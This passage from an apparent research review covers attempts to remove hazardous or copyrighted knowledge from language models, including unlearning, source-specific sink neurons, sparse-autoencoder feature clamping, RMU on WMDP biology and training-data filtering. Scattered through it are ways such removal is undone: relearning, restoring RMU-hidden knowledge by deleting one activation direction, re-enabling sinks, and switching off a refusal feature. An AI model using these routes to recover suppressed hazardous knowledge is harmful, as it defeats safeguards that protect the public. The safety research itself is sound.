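It is less certain whether the forgetting carries over to other languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which questions in Russian easily elicited Harry Potter facts from an unlearned model. Lynch and colleagues found that the forgetting mostly carried over to Spanish and Russian, but the original model performed so poorly in both languages that the comparison is weak.

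Newer methods lower the scores further. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) compared three methods on the chat version of the same Llama 2 model. One was the paper's own method, ELM, which trains the model to respond to text on a topic as it would if the prompt described the writer as a novice. Another was RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP.

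| Model | Harry Potter questions, four options (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 47.0 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 58.6 | 43.1 |
| RMU | 51.0 | 44.2 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 45.3 |

Guessing would score 25%, so even ELM left some knowledge accessible. *CALIBURN* (2026) reports larger drops in Qwen2.5-7B. Its method cut a score for knowledge of the books from 46.3 to 0.8 but lowered general knowledge by 5.2 points. A rival method, SatImp, reached 3.0 and lowered general knowledge by 1.7 points.

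A model can score low on a subject and still retain knowledge of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes training an unlearned model on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as the name of the school in *X-Men*. The trivia contained none of the answers about Harry Potter, but the model's scores on Harry Potter questions recovered strongly, sometimes to their old level or above. The answers must still have been in the weights, and practice with similarly worded questions was enough to bring them back. On this evidence, the 2023 method mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it, a distinction that *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) draws.

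### Why ordinary training mixes sources

These failures don't prove that knowledge of the books is inseparable from other knowledge, because all of these methods altered models that had learned the books through ordinary training, mixed in with other text.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested what that mixing does. They trained small models on simple children's stories and repeated 100 of them 128 times, so the models memorized them. In a second version, the repeated stories also contained strings of random tokens. The researchers then located and disabled the neurons most responsible for the memorized text. One of their two methods removed the random strings well with little other damage, but worked much less well on the natural stories.

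Their explanation is that a model memorizes natural text partly with the same neurons it uses for language in general. This weakens the argument from distinctive names, because even an unusual word like "Quidditch" appears in ordinary English sentences.

Forcing the separation didn't work well either. Ghosal and colleagues tried a form of gradient routing in which repeated text could update only designated neurons. The model predicted new text less well, and removing those neurons still damaged it because the other neurons had come to depend on them.

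### A separate set of neurons for each source

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces NULLs, a model design in which all sources train a common set of neurons and each source also trains some neurons of its own. A source can be one document, everything from one publisher, or a cluster of texts on a topic. In every MLP layer, the "backbone" neurons are active for all text. The rest form a pool of "sink" neurons, and each source activates a small, fixed selection of them.

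The only change to the transformer is an extra multiplication in the MLP layer:

h = SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x) ⊙ m(s).

Here *x* is the layer's input, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weight matrices, SiLU is a standard nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask *m(s)* is a list of ones and zeros for source *s*, and its backbone entries are always one. For the sinks, a random-number generator that starts from the source's identifier chooses which entries are one, so the same source always gets the same sinks.

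Nobody labels which facts are specific to a source. When the model trains on an article containing a fact found nowhere else, the error pushes both the backbone and the article's sinks toward storing that fact. Before the model sees the article again, it trains on millions of others, which partly overwrite the fact in the backbone. Few of them activate the same sinks, so the fact builds up there. Once the sinks supply the right answer, the article produces little error and no longer pushes the backbone to store the fact. Other text then gradually erases what remains in the backbone. A fact that many articles repeat stays in the backbone because training keeps reinforcing it there.

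### Removing one article from Wikipedia

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article activated 100 of the sinks. Two articles would share 1.25 sinks on average, and each sink would serve about 75,000 articles. Each article's combination of 100 sinks is almost certainly unique, even though no single neuron is exclusive to one article.

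To test removal, the researchers turned off an article's sinks and turned on those of the most similar other article. They measured knowledge with fill-in-the-blank questions and a truth ratio. This ratio is the probability of the correct answer divided by the average probability of plausible wrong answers, adjusted for length. A ratio above 1 counted as knowing the fact.

Facts that appeared in several articles were almost unaffected. Most facts from only the target article fell toward zero, but some remained. The researchers compared these results with a model trained without the article and sorted the facts into three groups:

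- **Unique facts** appear in one source, and a model trained without that source gets them wrong.
- **Inferred facts** also appear in one source, but a model trained without it still gets them right.
- **Shared facts** appear in more than one source.

Turning off the sinks removed the unique facts and preserved the other two groups, as retraining did. The researchers used the retrained model to sort unique facts from inferred ones, so its results on those two groups follow from the sorting. The model with its sinks off played no part in the sorting, so its matching results are more informative. By contrast, two standard unlearning methods damaged facts in related articles about as fast as they removed the target.

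This separation cost little. Across four general benchmarks, the model averaged 0.560, compared with 0.555 for a standard transformer of the same size.

### Removing the books

Ghosal and colleagues trained another model with 1 billion weights on the seven Harry Potter books and C4, a large collection of web text, 3.8 billion tokens in total. They divided C4 into 5,000 clusters of similar text and treated the books as one more source. They also trained a control model on C4 alone.

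With the books' sinks off, the model predicted the text of the books and answered 200 fill-in-the-blank questions as well as the control did. Given the first words of the first novel, it mentioned Hogwarts and Dudley with the sinks on, but wrote about a city council with them off. Prompts optimized to extract passages from the books worked about as poorly on the model with the sinks off as on the control.

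The relearning test is the strongest evidence. The researchers trained the models on some of the books' text and measured how well they predicted the rest. A standard model had unlearned the books through negative preference optimization, a common method that lowers the probability a model assigns to the text it is meant to forget. It recovered within 10 training steps. The model with its sinks turned off improved only about as fast as the control, which had never seen the books.

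The result still falls short of removing all knowledge of Harry Potter from a model. C4 presumably includes many web pages about the series, so the control probably had some knowledge of it too. The result also depends on the sinks staying off. Anyone with the model's weights could turn the sinks back on unless the developer had permanently set the sinks' weights to zero, which the researchers describe but did not test.

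Permanent deletion would also damage other sources that use the same sinks. In the Wikipedia model, deleting one article's sinks would remove 1.25% of the pool in every layer, and deleting the sinks of 80 articles would remove about 63%. Developers could avoid this by treating a whole subject as one source, but they would have to decide that before training. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a removal request that doesn't match a source. They also have not tested larger models.

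### Unique, inferred and shared facts in a fictional world

The three groups help explain why a model can forget the books and still know about Harry Potter. The researchers measured the groups only on Wikipedia, so the examples below show how the distinction would apply to the novels.

On the day the first book begins, the infant Dudley Dursley learns a new word. The word can't be inferred from the rest of the story, and few other texts are likely to mention it. If so, this is a unique fact, and a model that wasn't trained on the books could only guess the word.

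A language model could infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings even if its training data excluded the books and no remaining text called them brother and sister. For example, one web page might name Arthur Weasley as Ron's father and another might name him as Ginny's. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses this family to show how a model can reconstruct a missing fact.

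The fact that Hogwarts is a school for wizards also appears in film reviews, encyclopedias and lists of fictional schools, so it stays in the training data even if the novels are removed.

A fact's group depends on what the forget set includes. If the set included everything ever written about Harry Potter, the purpose of Hogwarts would become a unique fact and disappear with the rest. A model can learn even exact sentences from several sources. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but when Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it could reproduce passages that the book quotes from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Those passages probably appear in its training data because they are all over the internet.

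*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if the remaining facts still imply the one removed. To remove the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings, it isn't enough to also delete the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father, because facts about their mother, Molly, or any one of their brothers still imply it.

Wang and colleagues measured this problem with 100 Harry Potter facts that had especially many such routes. Qwen3.5-27B had enough knowledge to support about 32 routes per fact. A route fails if any fact on it is missing, so their method searches for the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every route it has found. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident in it.

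The table shows one unlearning method applied to Gemma4-31B. The first score ranges from 0 (the routes are as strong as before) to 1 (all the routes are broken). The second is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer did not change.

| Facts removed | Routes weakened | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and the selected supporting facts | 0.583 | 0.844 |
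| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 |

Breaking nearly all the routes changed the answers to about four fifths of the nearby questions. The scores measure whether the model still knows the supporting facts, not whether it would combine them without help, so they may overstate how often the model would recover a removed fact. But they show that even in a fictional world, preventing a model from inferring a fact can disrupt far more nearby knowledge than removing the fact itself.

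### What hazardous science lacks

Hazardous science has fewer of the features that make the novels a favorable case. Eldan and Russinovich warned that the books' distinctive names may have helped their method, and that non-fiction has fewer such terms and more general ideas. A sentence about Quidditch still makes sense if the game is called Skyball, but replacing the name of a common enzyme with an invented one makes a true sentence false, and training on it could damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

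Scientific knowledge also lacks a clear set of sources. Textbooks, papers, lecture notes and forum posts repeat the same facts, so more of them are likely to be shared.

Scientific facts also constrain one another, unlike many invented ones. A model that never saw a particular paper may be able to derive some of its results from textbooks, but it couldn't derive the name of Harry's owl that way.

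## Features and neurons that stand for dangerous subjects

Hazardous science has no short list of source texts to delete, so a developer might instead look for the parts of a trained model that represent it. Researchers have found directions in activation space, and single neurons, that respond to subjects such as biological weapons or insecure code. Switching off one of these parts would remove the model's knowledge of a subject only if the part held all of that knowledge, and as in the cheese example, a part that responds to a subject need not contain the facts about it. Models also seem to store many concepts in overlapping directions, so removing one can disturb others.

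### More features than dimensions

Text mentions far more concepts than a residual stream has dimensions. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could hold only 4,096 features. Many researchers think models store more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

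Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to inspect completely. Such a network receives a list *x* of *n* feature values, most of which are zero. It squeezes them into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction. Training adjusts *W* and the offsets *b* to bring *y* as close to *x* as possible. The overlaps between features form the matrix *W*ᵀ*W*, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly the network reproduces each feature, and the others measure how much one feature leaks into another.

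For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair an overlap of −0.5. Suppose *b* is zero and only one feature is active, with a value of 1. The network computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, and the output is correct. If two features are active at once, the network computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so it outputs both at half their true value. The average error from superposition therefore increases with how often features are active together.

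Some features may get no direction at all. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a toy network can represent more features than it has dimensions and still leave some out. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that frequent features tend to be better represented, and that most features have vectors of either nearly full length or almost zero length. If language models behave similarly, a detail that appears in a handful of specialist papers may have no direction of its own, and the model would have to express it through more common features.

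Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but they were much less sure that the geometry of their toy models would carry over.

### How much a deletion removes

Deleting a feature does more damage the more its direction overlaps with those of other features. To delete a direction from the residual stream, a developer subtracts the part of every activation that lies along it. This also removes a little of any other feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to the deleted one.

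The size of that loss is easy to calculate for a feature that points in a random direction. Scale its vector to length 1, and choose coordinate axes so that one of them lies along the deleted direction. The squares of the 4,096 coordinates add up to 1. Because the feature's direction is random, no axis is special, and each square averages 1/4,096, or 0.024%. Deleting one direction sets one coordinate to zero, so it removes 0.024% of the feature's squared length on average. More generally, deleting a subspace of *k* dimensions out of *d* removes

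average share of squared length lost = k / d.

Deleting 1,000 dimensions removes an average of 1,000/4,096, or about 24%, of a random direction's squared length, and nearly all random directions would lose between 22% and 27%. A feature that loses 24% of its squared length becomes about 13% shorter. A model might still work with one feature shortened this much, but this deletion would shorten nearly all of them.

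The same arithmetic shows why superposition depends on few features being active at once. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 300 features are active at equal strength, their leakage into any other feature adds up to roughly √300/64, or 27% of a feature's normal strength. With 4,096 active features, the leakage would be about as strong as the feature itself.

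All these figures assume random directions, but the directions for related subjects are not random. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) mapped features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that features with similar meanings usually had similar directions. For example, a feature for immunology was close to features for weakened immune systems, vaccines, and particular diseases such as flu. One plausible reason is that these subjects require many of the same predictions, so the model can reuse the same later steps.

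If the directions for a hazardous subject and a harmless one have a cosine similarity of 0.5, deleting the hazardous direction removes 25% of the harmless one's squared length, about a thousand times as much as deleting a random direction would. Deleting a direction for dangerous virology would therefore probably do little damage to a model's knowledge of French geography, but it could do a lot to its knowledge of vaccine research.

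### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features chosen from a large dictionary. For an activation *x*, it computes the strength of each feature and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

The vector *eᵢ* detects feature *i*, and *dᵢ* is the direction that the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. The numbers *aᵢ* and the vector *c* are learned offsets. Training minimizes

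‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖.

The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the other penalizes using many features at once. Training uses no human labels. After training, researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most and by changing its strength to see how the output changes.

Anthropic (2023) used the method to break down 512 neurons of a small language model into dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. Templeton and colleagues then applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

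The unexplained remainder is a problem for removing knowledge because it may contain part of that knowledge. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with a reconstruction from the autoencoders of the time typically made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

The number of features for a subject also depends on the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. There is therefore no single number of features that a model uses for virology. A subject can look localized in a small dictionary because the dictionary has merged the subject's parts.

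### Detecting a subject and knowing about it

Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the production of biological weapons, one for security vulnerabilities in code, and one for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. They warned readers not to infer much from the existence of such features, because we should expect any model trained on varied text to recognize these subjects.

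Some of the features clearly affect what the model does. Setting the vulnerability feature to five times its observed maximum made the model write a short program with a memory error that it otherwise avoided. But the feature also responded to pictures of people bypassing physical security measures, and the backdoor feature responded to pictures of hidden cameras, so the two seem to represent the broad ideas of insecurity and concealed access. Knowledge of how a programming language handles memory must come from elsewhere in the model, and the vulnerability feature affects whether the model uses that knowledge to write a sound program or a faulty one.

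A feature that responds to dangerous subjects can help a model refuse. Templeton and colleagues looked for the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" when someone asked how to make an illegal drug. They found a general feature for harmful content, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft and violence. Deleting it might make the model more willing to answer without removing any of its knowledge of chemistry.

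The absence of a feature is equally weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in the training data. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. A model can also represent a concept by combining features. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Rare technical details that worry developers could well exist only as such combinations, and each part would have harmless uses.

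A search for features that are highly active on hazardous text can also miss the ones that supply the answer. Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then turned off the active features one at a time. Features for Bryant, California, Los Angeles and the Lakers all helped to produce "Sacramento". The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

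### Switching off biology features

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) is the most direct test of whether features can be used to remove hazardous knowledge. The researchers tested the chat versions of two small Google models, the original Gemma and Gemma 2, each with roughly 2 billion weights, on the biology questions from WMDP. They chose biology because the models did worse on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions.

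The original Gemma answered 560 of the 1,273 questions correctly (44.0%), some of them by luck. To filter out lucky answers, the researchers put each question's four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly every time. The filter was imperfect, because on 39 of the 172 the model still chose correctly in all 24 orders when the researchers left out the question and showed only the options. Some answers can be guessed from the options alone, since the longest option is correct for 42% of the biology questions in WMDP.

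Their case study used one feature from layer 9 of the original Gemma's 18 layers. It was active on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. The researchers gave the model a question about antibiotic resistance in the microbes that bats carry, and changed the feature's value wherever it was active.

When the feature was set to zero, which deletes it, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Setting it to −5 changed almost nothing. The probability of the right answer began to fall between −10 and −15, and at about −18 to −20 the model chose one particular wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest natural value on WMDP text was 10.88, so the researchers had to push it almost twice as far in the opposite direction to get that wrong answer.

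This suggests that the feature did not store the answer. If it had, deleting it should have made the model unsure. The failed deletion is consistent with the geometry above, in which one direction is a tiny part of the space and other features can carry the same information. The strong negative value may work as a kind of steering, by giving later layers misleading information. When the researchers reordered the options, the model failed in 19 of the 24 orders. For other questions and features, it failed in 2 to 24 orders.

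Side effects outside biology were small. Setting the feature as low as −30 did not lower the model's score on unrelated multiple-choice questions, and the loss on general web text rose only slightly at values down to about −20. Random features either changed no answers or caused much more damage. However, the researchers measured side effects on US history, geography, computer science, human aging and web text. These tests show little about the rest of biology, where a feature for natural selection and mutation is presumably useful.

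A single feature affected only some of the questions, so the researchers changed 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma 2. They discarded features active on more than 1% of ordinary Wikipedia text and, from the rest, chose those most often active on hazard-related biology text. They compared the results with those of RMU, which retrains some of the model's weights to disrupt its activations on such text.

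Changing features and RMU could lower the biology score to similar levels. Changing features harmed answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but it appeared to harm web text prediction less. Changing ten features gave a better trade-off on web text than changing 20 or 50. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the method could not succeed without a large change to either the autoencoders or the way of intervening.

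They also tested whether the features' own directions mattered by pushing the model along a random feature's direction whenever a chosen biology feature was active. In Gemma 2, this removed much less biology knowledge and did more damage, so the features' own directions seem to have mattered. In the original Gemma, the random directions worked just as well. The biology features there apparently served to detect the subject, and almost any strong push could then spoil the answer.

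The intervention did not change the weights of either model, so the knowledge was still in them, and anyone who had the weights could recover it by leaving out the intervention. Farrell and colleagues note that the method could still help a company that lets users reach its model only through its own servers.

In *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) later set features to fixed values only under certain conditions, and reported results that "bring back optimism" about the approach. Other methods change a model's internal representations instead. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses an autoencoder to guide the change, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive autoencoders to make it more selective. Better selectivity would address Farrell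 and colleagues' complaint about side effects, but to show that hazardous biology is separable, a method would also have to spare neighboring biology and pass a relearning test.

### Are neurons already readable?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed too confusing to study. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron has to take part in several of them. Templeton and colleagues' results fit this view, since 82% of the features they sampled had no closely matching neuron (the highest correlation was 0.3 or less).

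In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the early examples, now attributes the confusing neurons mostly to flawed architectures and weak tools. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

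Cammarata's explanation for many apparently mixed neurons is that they start with one idea and expand to related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. The 90% figure therefore depends on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

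Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many "expert" MLP networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons were still truly polysemantic.

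Research from outside Goodfire partly supports this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons could control a model's behavior on a grammar task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of Anthropic's fellowship program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

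These results weaken the claim that neurons are hopelessly mixed, but they don't show that features never overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, for example when perpendicular features don't line up with the neurons. Conversely, readable neurons can still write overlapping vectors to the residual stream. Wybitul and colleagues' small transformer has 65,536 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream with only 1,024 dimensions, so at most 1,024 of those vectors can be mutually perpendicular.

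### Readable neurons and whole domains

A developer can understand what a neuron does and still be unable to remove it safely. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John", both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching the neuron off could weaken the model's recall of both a fact about computer security and a fact about the Bible.

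Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could follow how the model recalled it. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. This distribution is consistent with the backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found. It also makes a whole domain harder to remove, because some neurons with such broad functions are likely to serve ordinary science too.

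A model can use a fraction of its neurons on each token and still use hundreds of thousands of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's experiment. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of conventional models, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one of them. These counts cover everything involved in predicting a token, including grammar, so they don't measure how many neurons hold a subject.

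One of Cammarata's findings gives some reason to expect that dangerous knowledge will be easier to separate from ordinary knowledge in larger models. Small image models had neurons for broad categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models follow the same pattern, a small model might use one set of neurons for everything about viruses, while a large one may have some that respond only to the dangerous parts. Testing this would require counting the neurons a model needs for hazardous virology and how many of those it also needs for ordinary medicine. The 90% estimate doesn't provide that count, because a neuron that represents only viruses would pass as clean even though the model needs it for both subjects.

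*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons on practical safety tasks. Neurons chosen for their meaning detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They could also steer a model about as well as trained methods could. Shone and Dunlap then used neurons to examine models after unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

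## Biology and virology

In biology, researchers have tried both main ways of removing hazardous knowledge, unlearning and data filtering.

### What the domain contains

The biology questions in WMDP fall into six categories: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and "expanding access", meaning developments that let more people do such work. Some questions test isolated facts, such as the year a government closed a weapons program. Like the location of the Space Needle, this is a fact on which little else depends. Other questions test laboratory practice, such as how to measure a property of a virus or why an experiment failed.

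Ordinary medicine also uses much of this knowledge. Many gene therapies depend on viral vectors, which are viruses modified to carry genes into cells, and reverse genetics helps researchers develop vaccines. Both rely on cell culture, DNA analysis and statistics, which cancer laboratories need as much as virology laboratories do. Li and colleagues mainly wrote questions about offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures could do harm. But knowing how a virus spreads can help both an attacker and a public health agency, so choosing questions carefully can't fully separate the two uses.

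### How RMU works

The best-known attempt to unlearn hazardous biology is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP. It uses two copies of a model, keeping one frozen as a reference and training the other.

The method first picks a layer and a random direction *u*, a vector of length 1 that stays the same throughout. It then runs the trainable copy on hazardous text. For biology, this text came from the research papers behind the WMDP questions. At the chosen layer, RMU measures how far the activation for each token is from *c·u*, a point at distance *c* in the random direction:

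forget loss = average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text.

Next, it runs both copies on ordinary Wikipedia text and measures how far the trainable copy has moved away from the frozen one:

retain loss = average of ‖h_new − h_frozen‖² over the tokens of ordinary text.

Training reduces a weighted sum of the two:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss.

For Zephyr-7B, the researchers chose layer 7, with *c* at 6.5 and α at 1,200. The loss therefore weighted a given squared distance 1,200 times as heavily on ordinary text as on hazardous text. RMU changed only the MLP weights in layers 5, 6 and 7, in no more than 500 updates.

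After training, hazardous text produces unusually large activations in a direction that the later layers can't process properly, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. In Yi-34B, activations on hazardous biology papers grew sharply after about 200 updates, while those on general biology papers stayed close to their original size. The edited layers had therefore learned to distinguish the two kinds of text, even though the training didn't use the general papers.

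### What the models lost

The table shows percent accuracy before and after RMU. The researchers removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. They used the released version of WMDP, so the starting scores differ slightly from those for the early version. General knowledge is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | Introductory virology | College biology | General knowledge |
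|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The WMDP scores fell most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing, while scores on general knowledge fell by only one or two points. The models also remained fluent. Zephyr-7B's score on a ten-point test of conversation, for example, fell from 7.33 to 7.10.

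RMU removed essentially all of Zephyr-7B's and Yi-34B's margin above chance on introductory virology, and about 63% of Mixtral's. In college biology, the three models lost between 2% and 11% of their margin above chance. RMU therefore separated virology from the rest of biology quite well, but it did not separate dangerous virology from introductory virology.

The Wikipedia text used as the retain set had almost no examples of harmless virology for RMU to protect. This is a simpler explanation for the result than the two kinds of virology being inseparable in the model, though that remains possible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine exactly what to keep with such a retain set.

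### Does the edit show where the knowledge was?

RMU changed three layers, and the model stopped answering questions about hazardous biology. This gives little reason to think those layers held the knowledge, because RMU's loss doesn't identify the weights that store a fact. It only trains the model to produce a meaningless activation at one layer when it processes hazardous text, which would disrupt recall even if every fact were stored intact in later layers.

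The method's history supports this reading. An earlier version, called CUT, pushed activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Further tests showed that the larger activations caused the effect, and that a random direction worked just as well. Farrell and colleagues also found that, in the original Gemma, pushing in a random direction worked as well as pushing along a biology feature.

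The choice of layer isn't evidence of where the knowledge is stored either. The researchers tried many layers and kept the settings that worked best. RMU works poorly in deeper layers when the activations there are already larger than the target *c·u*, so a search would tend to favor early layers regardless of where the model stored its knowledge of biology.

Attempts to undo the edit give more direct evidence. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an online post, describes an attempt by Arditi and Chughtai. They ran Zephyr-7B on hazardous prompts before and after RMU, averaged the difference in activations, and removed that one direction from the altered model, which restored some of the knowledge. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compares the same two versions of Zephyr-7B and reaches the conclusion in its title.

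Li and colleagues had contrary evidence. Their probes scored near chance, and they also ran an automated search for prompts that bypass safeguards. On the only biology question they tried, the search succeeded against the original Yi-34B within 50 steps but failed against the altered version after 2,500.

These results are compatible. If RMU scrambles the activations at layer 7, later layers never retrieve the facts, so a probe can't detect them in the activations. The facts can still be in the later weights, and the model can recall them again when someone removes the interference.

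### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data avoids this ambiguity because the model never learns from the removed text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch and varied how much hazardous biology the training data contained.

The filter had up to two stages. The first was a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. To build it, the researchers had the language model Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 of the papers behind the WMDP questions, then check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if hazard-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers. The filter flagged any document with two or more of the terms.

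The second stage was a classifier, a small language model trained to distinguish hazard-related documents from others. It reviewed the flagged documents and removed any that it gave more than about a 1% probability of being hazard-related. The researchers set the threshold this low because they preferred to remove too much text rather than too little. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used to train one model.

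Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and question-answer data. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist in both phases. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the first phase, or roughly 35 million, and 9.36% from the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. Training for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that all the models were trained on the same number of tokens.

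### How cleanly the text can be marked off

A filter's precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target domain, and its recall is the share of the domain's documents that it flags. If hazardous biology had its own vocabulary, as the Harry Potter books do, a keyword filter could score close to 100% on both.

The blocklist had a recall of 98% on a test set of research papers and rewritten versions of them, but a precision of only 58%. By these figures, it also flagged about half of the harmless documents. When the researchers added web pages to the test, precision fell to 44%. The list includes terms such as "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", which are common in ordinary medicine.

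The blocklist's precision was probably much lower on real training data than on the test set, because hazard-related documents are far rarer on the web. Llama 3.3 70B classified about 8,500 of roughly 75,000 flagged web documents, or 11%, as hazard-related. If that rate holds for the whole first phase, about 1% of all documents in that phase were both flagged and hazard-related, and the blocklist removed nearly eight harmless documents for each of them.

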